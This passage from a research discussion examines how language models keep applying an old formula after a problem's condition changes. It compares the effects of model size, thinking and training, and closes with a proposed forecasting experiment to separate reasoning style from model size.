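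All 16 open-model configurations did worse when the condition changed, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of the value given by the old formula. Neither greater size nor thinking consistently narrowed the gap. Warning the models that the usual formula did not apply recovered at most 8.4 points, while giving them the correct formula removed most of the gap.

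A model could notice that a problem had changed and still use the old formula. DeepSeek V4 Flash said that the usual formula failed in 32% of the changed problems and 6% of the unchanged ones. Yet its wrong answers to the changed problems matched the old formula about equally often whether it had judged the formula invalid (53%) or valid (52%). Ran and colleagues also rewarded Qwen3-8B for judging correctly whether the formula applied. It became much better at judging this for formulas it had not trained on, but its accuracy on the changed problems rose by only 2 to 9 points across all the training methods. A model can therefore learn to check a rule in its reasoning without its answers improving much.

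Training on the problems themselves could make up for a large difference in size. On 46 problems built around a changed condition, training raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 34.8% to 54.9% with thinking off. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters and no such training, scored 56.5%. This is stronger evidence that training matters than that reasoning style does, because the reward was mostly for correct answers and the models wrote programs without a thinking stage.

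The strongest models did much better on the same 46 problems. With thinking off, GPT-5.5 scored 78.3% and GPT-5.4 71.0%, while every frontier model with thinking on scored between 97% and 99%. Reasoning may help only when a model knows a formula to replace the old one. Qwen3-8B never produced a correct answer for 14 of the formulas in 1,280 attempts, and it still failed on 13 of them after reinforcement learning without prior training on worked solutions.

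In Ran and colleagues' problems, the prompt states the new condition, but a forecaster facing the jump from 100 to 140 has to find the change in the numbers. The replacement rule, averaging the values since the change, is easy to apply once the change is found.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that reasoning style can matter as much as model size. Changing the style of a fixed model can have a large effect on altered arithmetic, logic questions and number puzzles, but little effect on ordinary school mathematics. The river questions come closest to comparing style and size on one task, and there thinking made up part of the difference between small and large models. None of these studies varied style and size separately on a series with a regime shift. The task with made-up words had such a shift, and both size and fine-tuning helped, but the open models wrote no reasoning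 traces. The two sizes of Llama compared on epidemics wrote none either.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could give the series that jumps to 140 to a small and a large version of one model, trained the same way, and start each trace with one of two openings. The first would begin to add up all the values, and the second would begin to compare the early values with the late ones. If switching to the second opening changed the small model's forecast from 110 to 140, while the large model still answered 110 after the first, style would have mattered more than size on that series. The researcher would also need to test both openings on noisy series with no change, because a model that finds a jump in every series after the second opening has only replaced one shortcut with another.
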